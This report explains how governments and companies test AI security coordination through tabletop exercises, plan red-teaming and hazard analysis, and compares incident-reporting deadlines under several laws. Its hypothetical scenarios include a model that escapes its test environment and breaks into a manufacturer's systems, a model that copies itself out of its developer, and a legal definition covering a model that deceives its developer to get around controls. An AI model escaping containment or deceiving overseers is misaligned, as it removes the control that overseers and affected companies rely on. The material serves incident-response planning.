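# Testing AI security coordination with scenarios and exercises

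## What is tested, and how an exercise works

AI security coordination is the work organisations do together when someone steals or misuses an AI system, or when the system itself gets out of control. One company can rarely deal with such an event alone, because the information and the power to respond are split among the company that trained the model, the company whose computers run it, the government agency that investigates intrusions and the firm whose network is under attack. Governments, companies and researchers test their arrangements for this work by running through scenarios in advance, a practice that comes from military war games, disaster planning and computer security.

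Exercises are designed to find problems like the one in this invented incident. On a Friday evening, staff at a cloud provider notice that two hundred machines started from one customer's account are probing outside networks. The customer is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable AI models. An intruder has stolen one of its access keys and is using an unreleased model as an attack tool. The provider notifies the customer, as its contract requires, but the address on the account belongs to the billing department, which is closed until Monday.

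On Saturday morning the developer's security team finds the stolen key and cancels it. The team does not know about the two hundred machines, which stay logged in and keep running. Company procedure requires a report to the government only if someone has copied a model out of the building. The team sees no sign of that and closes the case. In the afternoon an electricity distributor discovers an intruder and reports it to the national cyber agency as an ordinary break-in. The agency traces the traffic to the cloud provider and asks whose account it is. The provider wants a legal order. The duty officer cannot sign one, and the official who can is on a plane. By the time a clerk at the developer opens Friday's notice, the distributor has cut power to two towns to keep the intruder away from its controls.

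Nobody in this story broke a rule, and the trouble arose at the hand-offs, the points where information, a decision or a task must pass from one organisation to another. A coordination failure is a bad outcome that arises at a hand-off, even if every organisation did its job. An exercise tests the institutional design, meaning the rules and roles that settle who must tell whom what and by when, who decides, and with what authority.

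### Who knows what, and who may do what

The developer knows the model, holds the records of who used it and has the widest choice of countermeasures. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with experts from industry and government, lists revoking customers' access, isolating the servers that run the model, freezing further training and going back to an earlier version known to be safe. Many of these measures are useless for an open-weight model, whose parameters anybody can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

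The cloud provider can see how many machines an account runs and where they send traffic, and it can switch them off, but it may not know what program they are running. The distributor sees the damage but can disconnect only its own equipment. The cyber agency has legal powers and intelligence from other cases, some of it classified, but Gekker and colleagues note that AI companies get only limited access to that intelligence.

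Outside evaluators and regulators are also involved. The evaluators, who test models for dangerous abilities, may know better than anyone in government what the stolen model can do, but they cannot stop it. Regulators have legal power over the companies but cannot observe the machines. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a method from safety engineering to AI companies. It adds senior company leadership, hubs that collect incident reports and operators of network infrastructure to the parties that may be able to change the outcome.

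### Five questions for sorting failures

The five questions below are this reference's own device for comparing exercises and incidents of very different kinds. No standard prescribes them.

1. Did anyone tell the right party?
2. Did the parties agree on what counted as serious?
3. Did anyone have the authority to act?
4. Did they have the skills and tools?
5. Did it happen in time?

The billing department example illustrates question 1. The cloud provider met its contractual duty to tell the developer, but nobody who could act on the information found out. The same failure can also occur between competing companies. Gekker and colleagues report that attacks one organisation discovers often stay unknown to the others until they happen again.

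Question 2 concerns escalation thresholds, the agreed conditions under which an incident passes to a higher authority or triggers a stronger response. In the example, the developer's threshold was a stolen model, while the distributor cared about any intruder in its network, whatever the intruder was using. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026), the thresholds that real developers publish also vary substantially, and nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one. The meaning of "incident" is unsettled too. Participants in a workshop on international security held by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley left open which model behaviours and misuses would qualify, as recorded in the proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023).

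The duty officer failed on question 3 because he knew what he needed but could not order it. Gekker and colleagues want response plans to name in advance who may take disruptive steps, such as disabling an application that customers depend on. This seems right, because a company will hesitate longest over the measures that cost it money.

For question 4, even if the provider had handed over the account records at once, somebody at the agency would still have needed to recognise an AI agent at work in them. Mengesha and colleagues tried to rate whether governments could use such capabilities within the time allowed by each of a set of AI crises. In the large majority of cases, they judged that a government could not without preparing first. They found the gap wider for loss of control than for AI-enabled cyberattacks, where existing agencies can take up some of the work. The ratings are limited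 evidence because they cover only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no capability received more than two ratings.

Lateness often has another cause. Friday's notice had no effect until Monday because it went to the wrong desk, which belongs under question 1. Question 5 covers the remaining cases, in which the right people had the information, authority and tools but were still too slow. It is also the easiest of the five to measure. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system for frontier AI, would have exercises measure how long responders take to sort an alert by urgency and how long an intruder remains inside.

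### Building and running an exercise

*Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020) is the most detailed public account of how to run an exercise. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency maintains it as doctrine for everyone from city governments to federal departments. The National AI Centre's *Test your scenario* (2026) is an Australian government guide to a one-hour exercise for a single organisation. Both describe much the same steps.

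Planning starts with an objective, which has to be specific enough that the players can fail to meet it. In HSEEP's model objective, city staff must issue a public alert about a chemical spill within 15 minutes of first hearing of it. For the invented incident, a similar objective might be that someone at the developer who can shut down the account reads the cloud provider's warning within an hour. Security researcher Brian Donohue told the trade publication IT Brew that he thinks most people skip this step and end up playing "infosec Dungeons and Dragons" (infosec is short for information security).

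Under HSEEP, planners develop the scenario after setting the objectives, and it should be plausible, realistic and challenging. The choice of scenario matters because an organisation tends to prepare for whatever it has rehearsed. Mengesha and colleagues warn that in the United States, 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios dealt with terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. They propose declaring a few either-or features in advance, such as whether the harm is intended, and writing a scenario for every combination. Three such features give eight scenarios for each class of threat. Developers could also supply material from their own hazard analyses, as *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* suggests.

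Then the planners assign roles. Players respond to the events, a facilitator leads the discussion, and evaluators and note-takers observe. The planners normally do not play, since they know the script. In larger exercises, a group called the simulation cell speaks for every organisation that is not taking part. This is convenient, but it makes the exercise a weaker test of coordination. If the organisers play the cloud provider, for example, the exercise tests what the other players believe about the provider, and they learn little about the provider itself.

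During play, the organisers introduce injects, which are new information that changes the situation. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) describes them as prewritten messages, such as an e-mail or a news article. In the invented incident, a reporter might ring the distributor on Saturday night to ask whether an AI caused the blackout. An inject can also make someone unavailable. Betsy Soehren Jones, who leads exercises for energy companies, told Hurley about one in which the chief information officer is stuck in an elevator.

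Under HSEEP, planners of exercises with a live response keep a master list of events, with the scenario time, sender, recipient, message and expected reaction for each. Organisers can also use contingency injects when players fail to do something that the rest of the script depends on. For example, if nobody calls the cyber agency, an organiser playing the agency calls the players so that the exercise can continue. The missed call may be the most valuable finding of the day, but it is lost unless an evaluator writes it down.

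The National AI Centre allots ten minutes to the briefing, ten to a first discussion, thirty to injects and ten to agreeing on actions, for a group of three to five people who see the scenario for the first time that day. The facilitator needs to press for details. When a participant answers that "we would check the policy", the facilitator asks which policy, who owns it and where it is recorded. In an exercise across several organisations, the facilitator also needs to press participants about each other's arrangements, such as which number they would ring and who would answer it on a Saturday. Both guides also recommend an atmosphere without blame, because people who fear for their reputations will describe the procedure and not say what they would really do.

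During the exercise, the evaluators compare what the players do with what the plans require. This assessment is weak in practice. Vykopal and colleagues reviewed 14 papers on exercises of this kind, selected from the computing and engineering literature, and found that only three dealt with assessing participants. One of the three offered a structured method, in which observers score behaviour on timeliness, accuracy, relevance, completeness and cost-effectiveness. Six papers evaluated the exercise itself, but none reported a specific research method for doing so. Many claims about what exercises achieve therefore rest on the impressions of those present.

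Right after play ends, the players hold a debrief, called a hotwash, on what went well and badly. The organisers and evaluators hold a separate one. The after-action report is based on notes from both and describes what the exercise showed and what should change. In HSEEP it comes with an improvement plan that gives each correction an owner and a deadline, though this doesn't ensure that the owners act.

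### Talking about a response and carrying one out

HSEEP divides exercises into discussion-based ones, in which people talk about what they would do, and operations-based ones, in which they respond in real time by opening communications or moving people and equipment. The table lists the seven types. Its last column is an inference from HSEEP's definitions, not part of the doctrine.

| Type | Family | What participants do | What it can show about a hand-off |
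|---|---|---|---|
| Seminar | Discussion | Hear experts explain plans and authorities | Whether people know that a rule exists |
| Workshop | Discussion | Draft a plan, procedure or agreement | Whether the parties can agree on a rule |
| Tabletop exercise | Discussion | Say how they would respond to an unfolding scenario | Whether each side expects what the other side intends |
| Game | Discussion | Make decisions under set rules and face the consequences | What people choose when each option has a cost |
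| Drill | Operations | Practise one function within one organisation | Whether one end of the hand-off works |
| Functional exercise | Operations | Run command and communications in real time, usually with simulated movement of resources | Whether the message arrives, and how fast |
| Full-scale exercise | Operations | Mobilise real people and equipment from several organisations | Whether the receiver can act on the message |

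In this report, a crisis game is a game in which players act as decision-makers and must choose a course of action each turn.

HSEEP recommends a discussion-based exercise for reviewing a plan and an operations-based exercise for seeing whether responders can carry it out. The choice affects how well an exercise can test each of the five questions. A tabletop exercise is good at exposing a missing authority or conflicting definitions of "serious", because participants only have to compare answers. It provides poor evidence on speed, because a player who says that the call would take ten minutes is only estimating, and it takes a functional or full-scale exercise to time it. Tabletops cost less, however, and the exercises that US agencies held with AI companies in 2024 were tabletops.

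A single event can also combine the two families of exercise. Vykopal and colleagues cite Locked Shields, run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, and the European Union's Cyber Europe series. In both, some teams defend simulated computer networks while others handle decisions and communication. Public health exercises have gone further in working across borders. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) draws a lesson for AI from Polaris II, an April 2026 exercise in which the World Health Organization and several countries tested how information and personnel would move between them in an emergency.

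### Three activities with the name red-teaming

A red team is a group assigned to attack a system, plan or organisation to find its weaknesses. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the colour to the Prussian army's war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. The US National Security Agency brought the method to computer security in the 1980s. Since 2023 the term has spread through AI policy, where it can mean any of three activities. A company that reports "extensive red-teaming" may have done only one of them.

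In AI, red teaming usually means attacking a model. Testers talk to it and try to draw out false or harmful behaviour. This does not test any institution. It may produce a finding that somebody ought to pass on, but the work ends before anyone learns whether they would.

The older form of red-teaming, from computer security, is to attack an organisation's defences. The red team breaks into networks, sends deceptive e-mails or talks its way past the front desk, and in more ambitious tests it also watches whether the defenders notice and how they respond. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red-teaming is a specialised branch of this practice and that AI testers should also probe the ordinary software around the model. Gekker and colleagues propose that government agencies attack AI developers' defences, since the agencies have tools and intelligence that private testers lack.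 Gekker and some of the co-authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming, as they disclose. A test of an organisation's defences normally examines only that organisation. It includes a hand-off only if the defenders have to call somebody outside and the test continues until that person answers.

A red team can also attack a plan or rule on paper by looking for cases in which everyone follows the text and the result is still bad. Majumdar and colleagues say that challenging assumptions in this way was the original point of red-teaming, and they criticize AI companies for narrowing it to flaws in models. Governments have begun to use it. Mengesha and colleagues report that the UK's 2026 assessment of its 23 national response capabilities was the first to be red-teamed. For AI, *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its proposed thresholds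 against ten incidents and found that some depend on patterns visible only to someone with data from several developers. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) proposes that companies and governments file their response plans in a registry, partly so that others could challenge them before a crisis.

Of the three, only this one tests institutional design directly, and it requires only the documents and someone to read them as an adversary would. It could have caught the problem with the billing address, but it could not have shown that the only official able to sign the order would be on a plane, or whether the duty officer had ever read the rule.

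## Following a scenario through the written rules

Red-teaming a plan on paper takes the fewest resources of any test because it needs no players. The reader follows a scenario through the documents and checks who has to act at each step. The plan has a gap wherever the documents contain no answer or conflicting answers. The exercise can take from an afternoon to several months, depending on how thorough the reader wants to be. Researchers have developed several versions of it.

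### Policies that stop at prevention

In *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies*, Isaak Mengesha examines the safety policies that frontier developers publish. The policies are fairly specific about prevention. They describe levels of dangerous capability, state which safeguards each level requires, and name the people who decide whether to hold a model back. Mengesha then lists events for which the policies have no explicit triggers or response procedures. In one, a cyberattack spreads into the safety procedures of biology laboratories. In another, criminals use AI agents on a large scale. In a third, a model copies itself out of the company but fails to improve itself further, so nobody can say how dangerous it is. In a fourth, vulnerable people suffer serious psychological harm after long use of a chatbot.

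Mengesha's explanation is economic. If a developer keeps an emergency desk open all night, it pays all the salaries, but power companies, hospitals and competitors share the benefit. Each company therefore has a reason to let somebody else pay. A detailed response plan also limits managers' options and removes some vagueness that is useful in negotiations with regulators. Setting a trigger is hard too, because people stop taking it seriously if it goes off too easily, and the harm is already done if it goes off too late.

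This seems right for measures that mainly help others, such as warning a rival about an attack, but less convincing for measures that limit the developer's own losses. A company whose stolen model has blacked out two towns can expect lawsuits and lost customers, so it has a selfish reason to want a working emergency desk.

Mengesha also cites climate experiments by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which players contribute to a common fund and everyone suffers a loss if the total falls below a threshold. When players do not know where the threshold is, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it to succeed. Mengesha attributes this to doubt about what others will do. The parallel with AI is only partial, because companies that exchanged their response plans would better understand each other's intentions but would be no more certain where the dangerous threshold is.

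The proposed remedy is for the parties to exchange if-then notes in advance. Each party states what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it has set aside. In the stolen access key scenario, the cloud provider might write: "If one account starts scanning outside networks from more than a hundred machines, we suspend it within an hour and ring the customer's security desk." The developer would identify that desk in its own note, and anyone who compared the two notes could see that the provider had the billing department's address on record instead.

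Mengesha wants a public authority to run the full version, the registry of response plans. An independent panel would choose the scenarios, and developers, agencies, cloud providers and infrastructure operators would all file plans in a standard format. Companies with good plans could get lighter regulation or access to public computing power. A company might also post a bond, which it would lose if it failed to act when its own trigger was met. Mengesha thinks a much smaller version would still be useful, with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular tabletop exercises.

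Nobody has yet shown that such a registry works, and Mengesha describes how it could fail. Companies may file plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, which may make everyone feel safer than they should. Whoever picks the scenarios can also leave out inconvenient ones. Gruetzemacher (2026) agrees that response is neglected, with very little research on what to do once a system is out of control. However, *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* lists four frameworks on the subject, all from 2025 or 2026.

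### Asking what happens next

Mengesha starts from existing policies. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* is about proposals that nobody has adopted yet. The group is known for *AI 2027*, a detailed story about how AI might develop. Its test is to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. If the writer can't do it, something is probably wrong with the proposal. The post describes six things that tend to go wrong:

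- The proposal is an "applause light", a phrase such as "democratic, multinational development" that sounds good but has no plan behind it.
- It relies on a bad analogy. Retraining helped workers in earlier waves of automation, but it helps less if AI can also do the jobs they retrain for.
- It has a goal and no sequel. Someone who wants to beat China to human-level AI should be able to say what the United States would do the day after.
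- It assumes, for no stated reason, that somebody will act against their own incentives.
- Its parts contradict each other, or contradict what the writer expects to happen.
- It misses the part of the problem that decides the outcome.

The group gives an example from its own scenario, in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development before either has an AI that programs better than any human. A robust agreement would be much harder to reach without technology to verify compliance, and much of that technology did not exist. The writers therefore added an earlier crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they thought governments should do now. A reader can apply the same scrutiny to what follows the agreement. Both countries would have been racing until the day they agreed, so the reader should expect each of them to look for ways out, and should ask what the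 inspectors would do on finding one.

More generally, the post's question is whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the steps that best serve their interests. A commenter objects that some leaders act on ego or whim. The group answers in a note that people do not always act in their own interest, but that a scenario should explain why when they don't. The group also runs a tabletop game in which the players supply the incentives themselves.

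The AI Futures Project says that a proposal that passes the test may still be bad. The larger danger is that a vivid story seems likely just because someone has written it down. One remedy is to use several stories. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK government's science office (GO-Science), contains five, built by combining six major uncertainties. It deliberately leaves out any action by the UK government so that officials can add a policy to each story and see what changes.

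Scenarios are useful for security coordination when they continue past the point where a rule has been followed. A law that requires a company to report an incident can look complete even if it leaves open who reads the report, what that person can order, and whether the company under attack is told about it.

### Mapping who controls what

A story follows one path, and its writer may not think of the path that matters. Safety engineers in aviation, rail and car making use a more systematic method called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Its central idea is that a system can become dangerous even when every part works as designed, because of how the parts interact. This closely resembles a coordination failure. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* sets out four stages, which are easy to follow using the example of the stolen access key.

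The analyst first lists the losses that the people involved want to avoid, such as a blackout, and then the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard here is a state of the system that produces a loss if other conditions are bad enough. One example is an intruder using the developer's model to attack outside networks. The analyst then restates this hazard as a constraint on the system, that no intruder may use the model in this way.

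The next step is to draw a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, a team or a program. Arrows from a controller stand for commands, and arrows back to it stand for feedback, which is information about whether the command worked. In the example, an arrow runs from the developer to the rented machines because the developer can cancel the access key. No arrow runs back to the developer, because only the cloud provider can see whether the machines have stopped, and it reports to the billing department.

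In the third stage the analyst takes every command in the diagram and asks how it could become unsafe. There are four possibilities, and here they are for the command "cut off the account":

| How the command becomes unsafe | In the example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | The notice lies unread all weekend |
| Somebody gives it and it causes harm | The shutdown erases evidence that the cyber agency needs |
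| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The account goes dark after the distributor has cut the power |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The developer restores access on Sunday while the intruder still holds a second key |

The last stage is to work out what could cause each of these failures. For the unread notice, the analyst would look at who maintains the contact list and what prompts them to update it. The machines kept running after the developer had cancelled the key because the developer received no feedback that the command had failed, and so believed it had worked.

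*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot at Google that provides some evidence of the method's value. Two engineers worked on it part-time for five months and found defects. Had they known of these beforehand, they could probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for such a small effort, but the judgement was made in hindsight, and the pilot dealt with the reliability of one company's services. The engineers could presumably ask their colleagues how things worked. An analyst who wants to draw the diagram for a developer, a cloud provider, a power company and an intelligence agency needs all four to explain their internal procedures. Some will refuse, but the blank areas this leaves in the diagram still show the analyst where to look.

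### Scoring countries against a checklist

The broadest reviews of written rules are also the most superficial. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a writing group based mainly at research institutions in Beijing, applies a checklist to 24 countries, including the United States, China, India and Ethiopia. Researchers used public documents to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country, then used the answers to rate the country on 22 indicators. Each rating is one of five tiers, from S (the best) down to D, and the researchers count S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

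Six questions cover emergency response. Does the country have an emergency plan that covers AI? Does it have explicit arrangements for agencies to coordinate? Has it held an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024? Has it handled a real AI incident in that time? Has it published reviews or improvements afterwards? Is there any record that it restored a system or checked a correction? To reach tier A, a country needs the plan, either an exercise or a real incident, and one item from coordination, review and recovery. Because a real incident can replace an exercise, even a tier S country may never have rehearsed its plan.

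The indicator for cross-border work is stricter on this point. Tiers S and A both require participation in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario, and either an information-sharing arrangement or a joint warning.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | 16 |
| Emergency response and review | about 10 |
| Cross-border information sharing and joint exercises | 7 |
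| Reporting incidents and near misses | 6 |

Countries thus do better at watching for trouble than at passing on what they see, which fits Mengesha's argument. The scores need careful reading, however, because a "no" only means that the researchers found no public evidence, and governments have good reasons to keep some emergency plans secret. A "yes" may be just as misleading, since a country gets the same credit for a plan with phone numbers and named deputies as for two paragraphs about the importance of cooperation. The World Internet Conference itself warns against reading the results as a ranking. The checklist can show that a document exists, but to learn more than that, somebody has to follow a case through the document.

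### One break-in, seven deadlines

Suppose an outside evaluator is testing an unreleased model for a developer in California. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday 1 December 2026, a tester finds in the logs that the model has left the test environment, entered a pump manufacturer's systems and copied some files. Nobody is hurt. The evaluator tells the developer at noon. Who else must hear about it, and by when?

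California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, gives a frontier developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the reporting section reproduced by Counsel Stack. An analysis for the California State Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident, but the statute counts them from the day the developer discovers it, which makes the deadline 16 December. If the evaluator had spent a week double-checking the logs before calling, the deadline would be 23 December.

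The evaluator has no duty to report. It may write to the office as a member of the public, but the office "shall" review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. The tester would also lack whistleblower protection under SB 53, because the California Legislature removed contractors from those provisions.

It is also doubtful whether the developer has to report the break-in. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and in January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to have one, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026). Below that size, the law encourages reports but does not require them. The break-in also may not be a "critical safety incident", because the pump maker has only lost some files. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also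 counts, but the law limits that term to events on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage.

One part of California's definition might still cover the case. It includes a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, provided that this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Two competent lawyers, one of them paid by the developer, could disagree about whether the model deceived anyone or just used access that somebody had left unsecured, and about whether the test was designed to provoke this.

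SB 53 also requires a developer to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. On a literal reading, a loss of control becomes a critical safety incident only once it has injured somebody, so a model about to cause its first injury may not trigger the urgent warning. Perhaps no prosecutor would accept that reading, and a sensible company would call anyway, but this kind of test is meant to find such flaws.

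New York's RAISE Act has a shorter deadline of 72 hours. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), this period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or learns facts that make this reasonable to believe. If lives are at risk, the company must also give a warning within 24 hours, in addition to the fuller report. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) confirms that the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Even then, it would not help the pump maker much. Pozza, Scott and White note that New York aligned some of its key definitions with California's, and Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) lists the same requirement of death or bodily injury for a loss of control.

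The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI fits the case better. Under the version the European Commission published in July 2025, companies that sign the code promise to send the EU's AI Office an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. The limit is two days if the model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, ten for a death and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. If the developer has signed, the code covers this model and the breach is "serious", the report is due by Sunday 6 December.

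The general American rules on cyber incidents place the duty to report on the victim. A 2022 law known as CIRCIA will require companies in critical sectors to report a substantial incident to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it happened. The agency estimates that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). These duties don't apply until the final rule takes effect, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under White House review on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) predicts that it will apply from early 2027. Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most companies, though Mondaq's *Looming Incident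 Reporting Mandates* notes that defence contractors and publicly traded companies already have other reporting duties.

| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | In force in early December 2026? | Does it cover the break-in? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Developer to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days: 16 December | Yes | Probably not |
| SB 53, danger to life | Developer to police or another authority | 24 hours: noon, 2 December | Yes | No |
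| RAISE Act | Developer to a new state office in New York | 72 hours: noon, 4 December | No, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not |
| EU code of practice | Developer to the AI Office | 5 days: 6 December | Yes, for signatories | Probably, if the breach is serious |
| CIRCIA | Company in a critical sector to CISA | 72 hours from reasonable belief | No | Not yet |
| Defence contracts | Contractor to the Department of War | 72 hours | Yes | Only if the pump maker is a contractor |
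| Stock exchange rules | Listed company to the Securities and Exchange Commission | Four business days after finding the incident material | Yes | Only if the pump maker is listed |

The pump maker's deadlines all depend on it knowing about the break-in, and none of the seven rules requires anyone to tell it. California's office may forward a developer's report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention the victim. A contract or another law may fill the gap, and a decent company would tell the pump maker anyway. Still, in early December 2026 the developer could comply with SB 53 and the EU code while the pump maker, the only company that could close the hole in its network, did not know about the break-in.

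### Five hand-offs at 90%

Suppose everybody does want to pass the news on. The evaluator tells the developer, the developer tells the pump maker, the pump maker tells CISA, CISA tells the cloud provider whose machines the model used, and the cloud provider warns the other companies that those machines contacted. Say each of these five hand-offs works nine times out of ten, which sounds respectable. If they are independent, the chance that all five work is

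0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

The news fails to reach the end of the chain in about four cases out of ten. For it to get through in nine out of ten, each hand-off would have to succeed 97.9% of the time.

Both the 90% success rate and the independence of the hand-offs are made up. Suppose the 90% came from testing each hand-off separately, on ordinary and bad days alike. In a real incident, all five happen within the same few days and may fail for the same reason, such as every office being short of staff on Christmas Day. If nothing gets through on one day in twenty, and the hand-offs are independent on all other days, each can still average 90% while the whole chain works 72% of the time. At the extreme, if the five always succeed or fail together, the whole chain works 90% of the time.

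Dependence between hand-offs can also make the chain less likely to work. A small security team that spends the evening on the form for one regulator may not have time to call anyone else, so success at one hand-off causes failure at another. If no two hand-offs ever failed in the same incident, each failure would affect a different incident, and the chain would work only 50% of the time. The individual rates alone therefore show only that the chain's success rate is between 50% and 90%, and 59% is well towards the lower end of that range.

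A second route for each message, such as a second phone number, helps a great deal. If every hand-off has a backup that also works 90% of the time, and all the channels are independent, the chain succeeds in 95% of cases. Allowing for the one bad day in twenty, when the backups fail too, lowers the figure only to 94%. Both figures assume that somebody notices when the first call fails.

### What people do with the rules

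Reading the rules cannot establish the true value of that 90%. New York's clock starts when the developer has reason to believe that there was an incident, and CIRCIA's will start in much the same way for the victim. A company may be slow to reach that belief if the incident would be expensive. An engineer may be sure within ten minutes, while a manager wants a second opinion and a lawyer discourages staff from using the word "incident" in e-mails. The 72-hour period could therefore start days earlier or later, depending on whose judgement the company follows. The World Internet Conference recognises the general problem in its method, which does not accept the adoption of a rule as proof that anyone carries it out.

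Reading the documents can also make an arrangement look worse than it is. The tester who found the break-in may once have worked with the pump maker's head of security, and may ring her at five past nine. Because no law or contract mentions this call, a reader of the documents would mark the hand-off as missing, even though the call could do more good than all seven reports. But such contacts disappear when people change jobs, and nobody is warned that the arrangement depended on them.

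Finding out about either requires putting the people in a room and watching them. Mondaq advises companies to run a tabletop exercise before the new federal rule arrives, to test who decides and how fast. It adds that outside lawyers should ideally direct the exercise, to help keep the findings confidential. That is sound advice for one company, but confidentiality also makes anybody at the other end of a hand-off less likely to hear what went wrong.

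## Tabletop exercises with AI companies and security agencies

The US government held its first tabletop exercise with AI companies and security agencies in June 2024. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, brought more than 50 experts to a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, for four hours. The exercise was led by the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the part of CISA that plans and responds together with private companies. A second exercise followed in September, and in January 2025 CISA published a playbook, a written procedure for responding to a given kind of incident. This is the clearest public case of AI exercises contributing to an institutional design, though outsiders can't easily tell how much of the playbook the exercises changed.

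### Two exercises in 2024

CISA named 13 companies that took part in the first exercise, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and five government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. All 13 companies sell technology, and the published list includes no banks, hospitals or power companies, which are the organisations most likely to suffer damage. CISA seems to have noticed this gap, because it announced at the same time that the second exercise would include companies that build AI into critical infrastructure.

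The first scenario was a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA did not disclose the details at the time, which Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* calls standard practice, but it later posted the scenario online. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants in both exercises were to explore opportunities to share information, examine how companies respond to a multi-stage incident, identify weaknesses in everyone's response plans, and assess what companies and governments need from each other.

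These are sensible topics for a meeting, but they set no standard that participants could fail to meet. HSEEP's model objective, the public alert within 15 minutes, is much stricter. A comparable objective for the JCDC might have been that a company under attack reaches a named CISA analyst within an hour, and that the analyst warns other users of the same AI system by the end of the day. Four hours was also short for 50 people, since each would have had less than five minutes to speak if they had divided the time equally.

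The most specific lesson on record is about knowing whom to contact. Clayton Romans, associate director of the JCDC, told Axios that the exercise helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies when an AI incident happens, and helped the companies work out whom to contact in government. Whether anyone told the right party is the first of the five questions, and it was the first problem in the invented incident with the stolen access key.

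Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hosted the second exercise at its San Francisco headquarters. The exercise simulated an incident in the financial sector and, by Scale AI's count, drew more than 90 experts, some from financial firms. The company's account describes meaningful conversations, brainstorming about best practices, and its own approach to security, but mentions nothing that went wrong. Kyle Wilhoit of the security firm Palo Alto Networks was similarly general about the first exercise, telling Axios that it gave participants a chance to discuss current threats and imagine future ones. Companies have little reason to publicize a poor performance in an exercise attended by the FBI.

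By the second exercise, in September, CISA had a draft of the playbook, which it tested with AI companies and with infrastructure companies that use AI. Holding one exercise to gather material and another to test the draft is better than writing a plan first and rehearsing it years later. The weakness is that CISA tested its own draft and announced the results itself.

### What companies share, and what protects them

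CISA describes the published playbook as a guide for organisations that develop, supply or use AI. It covers how they can share information about incidents and vulnerabilities (weaknesses that an attacker could exploit), and what CISA may do with that information.

Under the playbook's basic procedure, a company that notices an attack or a flaw decides whether to report it to CISA. If it does, CISA decides what to do next, which may include warning others. Because the company's participation is voluntary throughout, the playbook cannot add reporting deadlines for AI incidents or give officials the power to demand a cloud provider's records.

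The legal protection comes from a much older law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Its initials are also CISA, so this report calls it the sharing law. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (Brown, 2026) lists its protections for companies. Competitors can exchange warnings without breaking antitrust law. A company that shares information can still keep its lawyers' advice confidential. The government has to treat commercial secrets as confidential, and the federal rules override conflicting state laws. The law also protects companies against lawsuits over what they share.

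It is less certain how well these protections fit AI. The law covers "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A list of the internet addresses that the two hundred rented machines were attacking would clearly qualify as an indicator. But suppose an outside evaluator has found that the stolen model is unusually good at breaking into power companies' control systems. This might be the most useful fact anyone could give the distributor, yet a cautious lawyer could still hesitate to call a model's ability an "indicator". According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the House of Representatives has passed a bill that would add a definition of AI to the law, though a definition alone might not settle such a case.

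### How much came from the exercises

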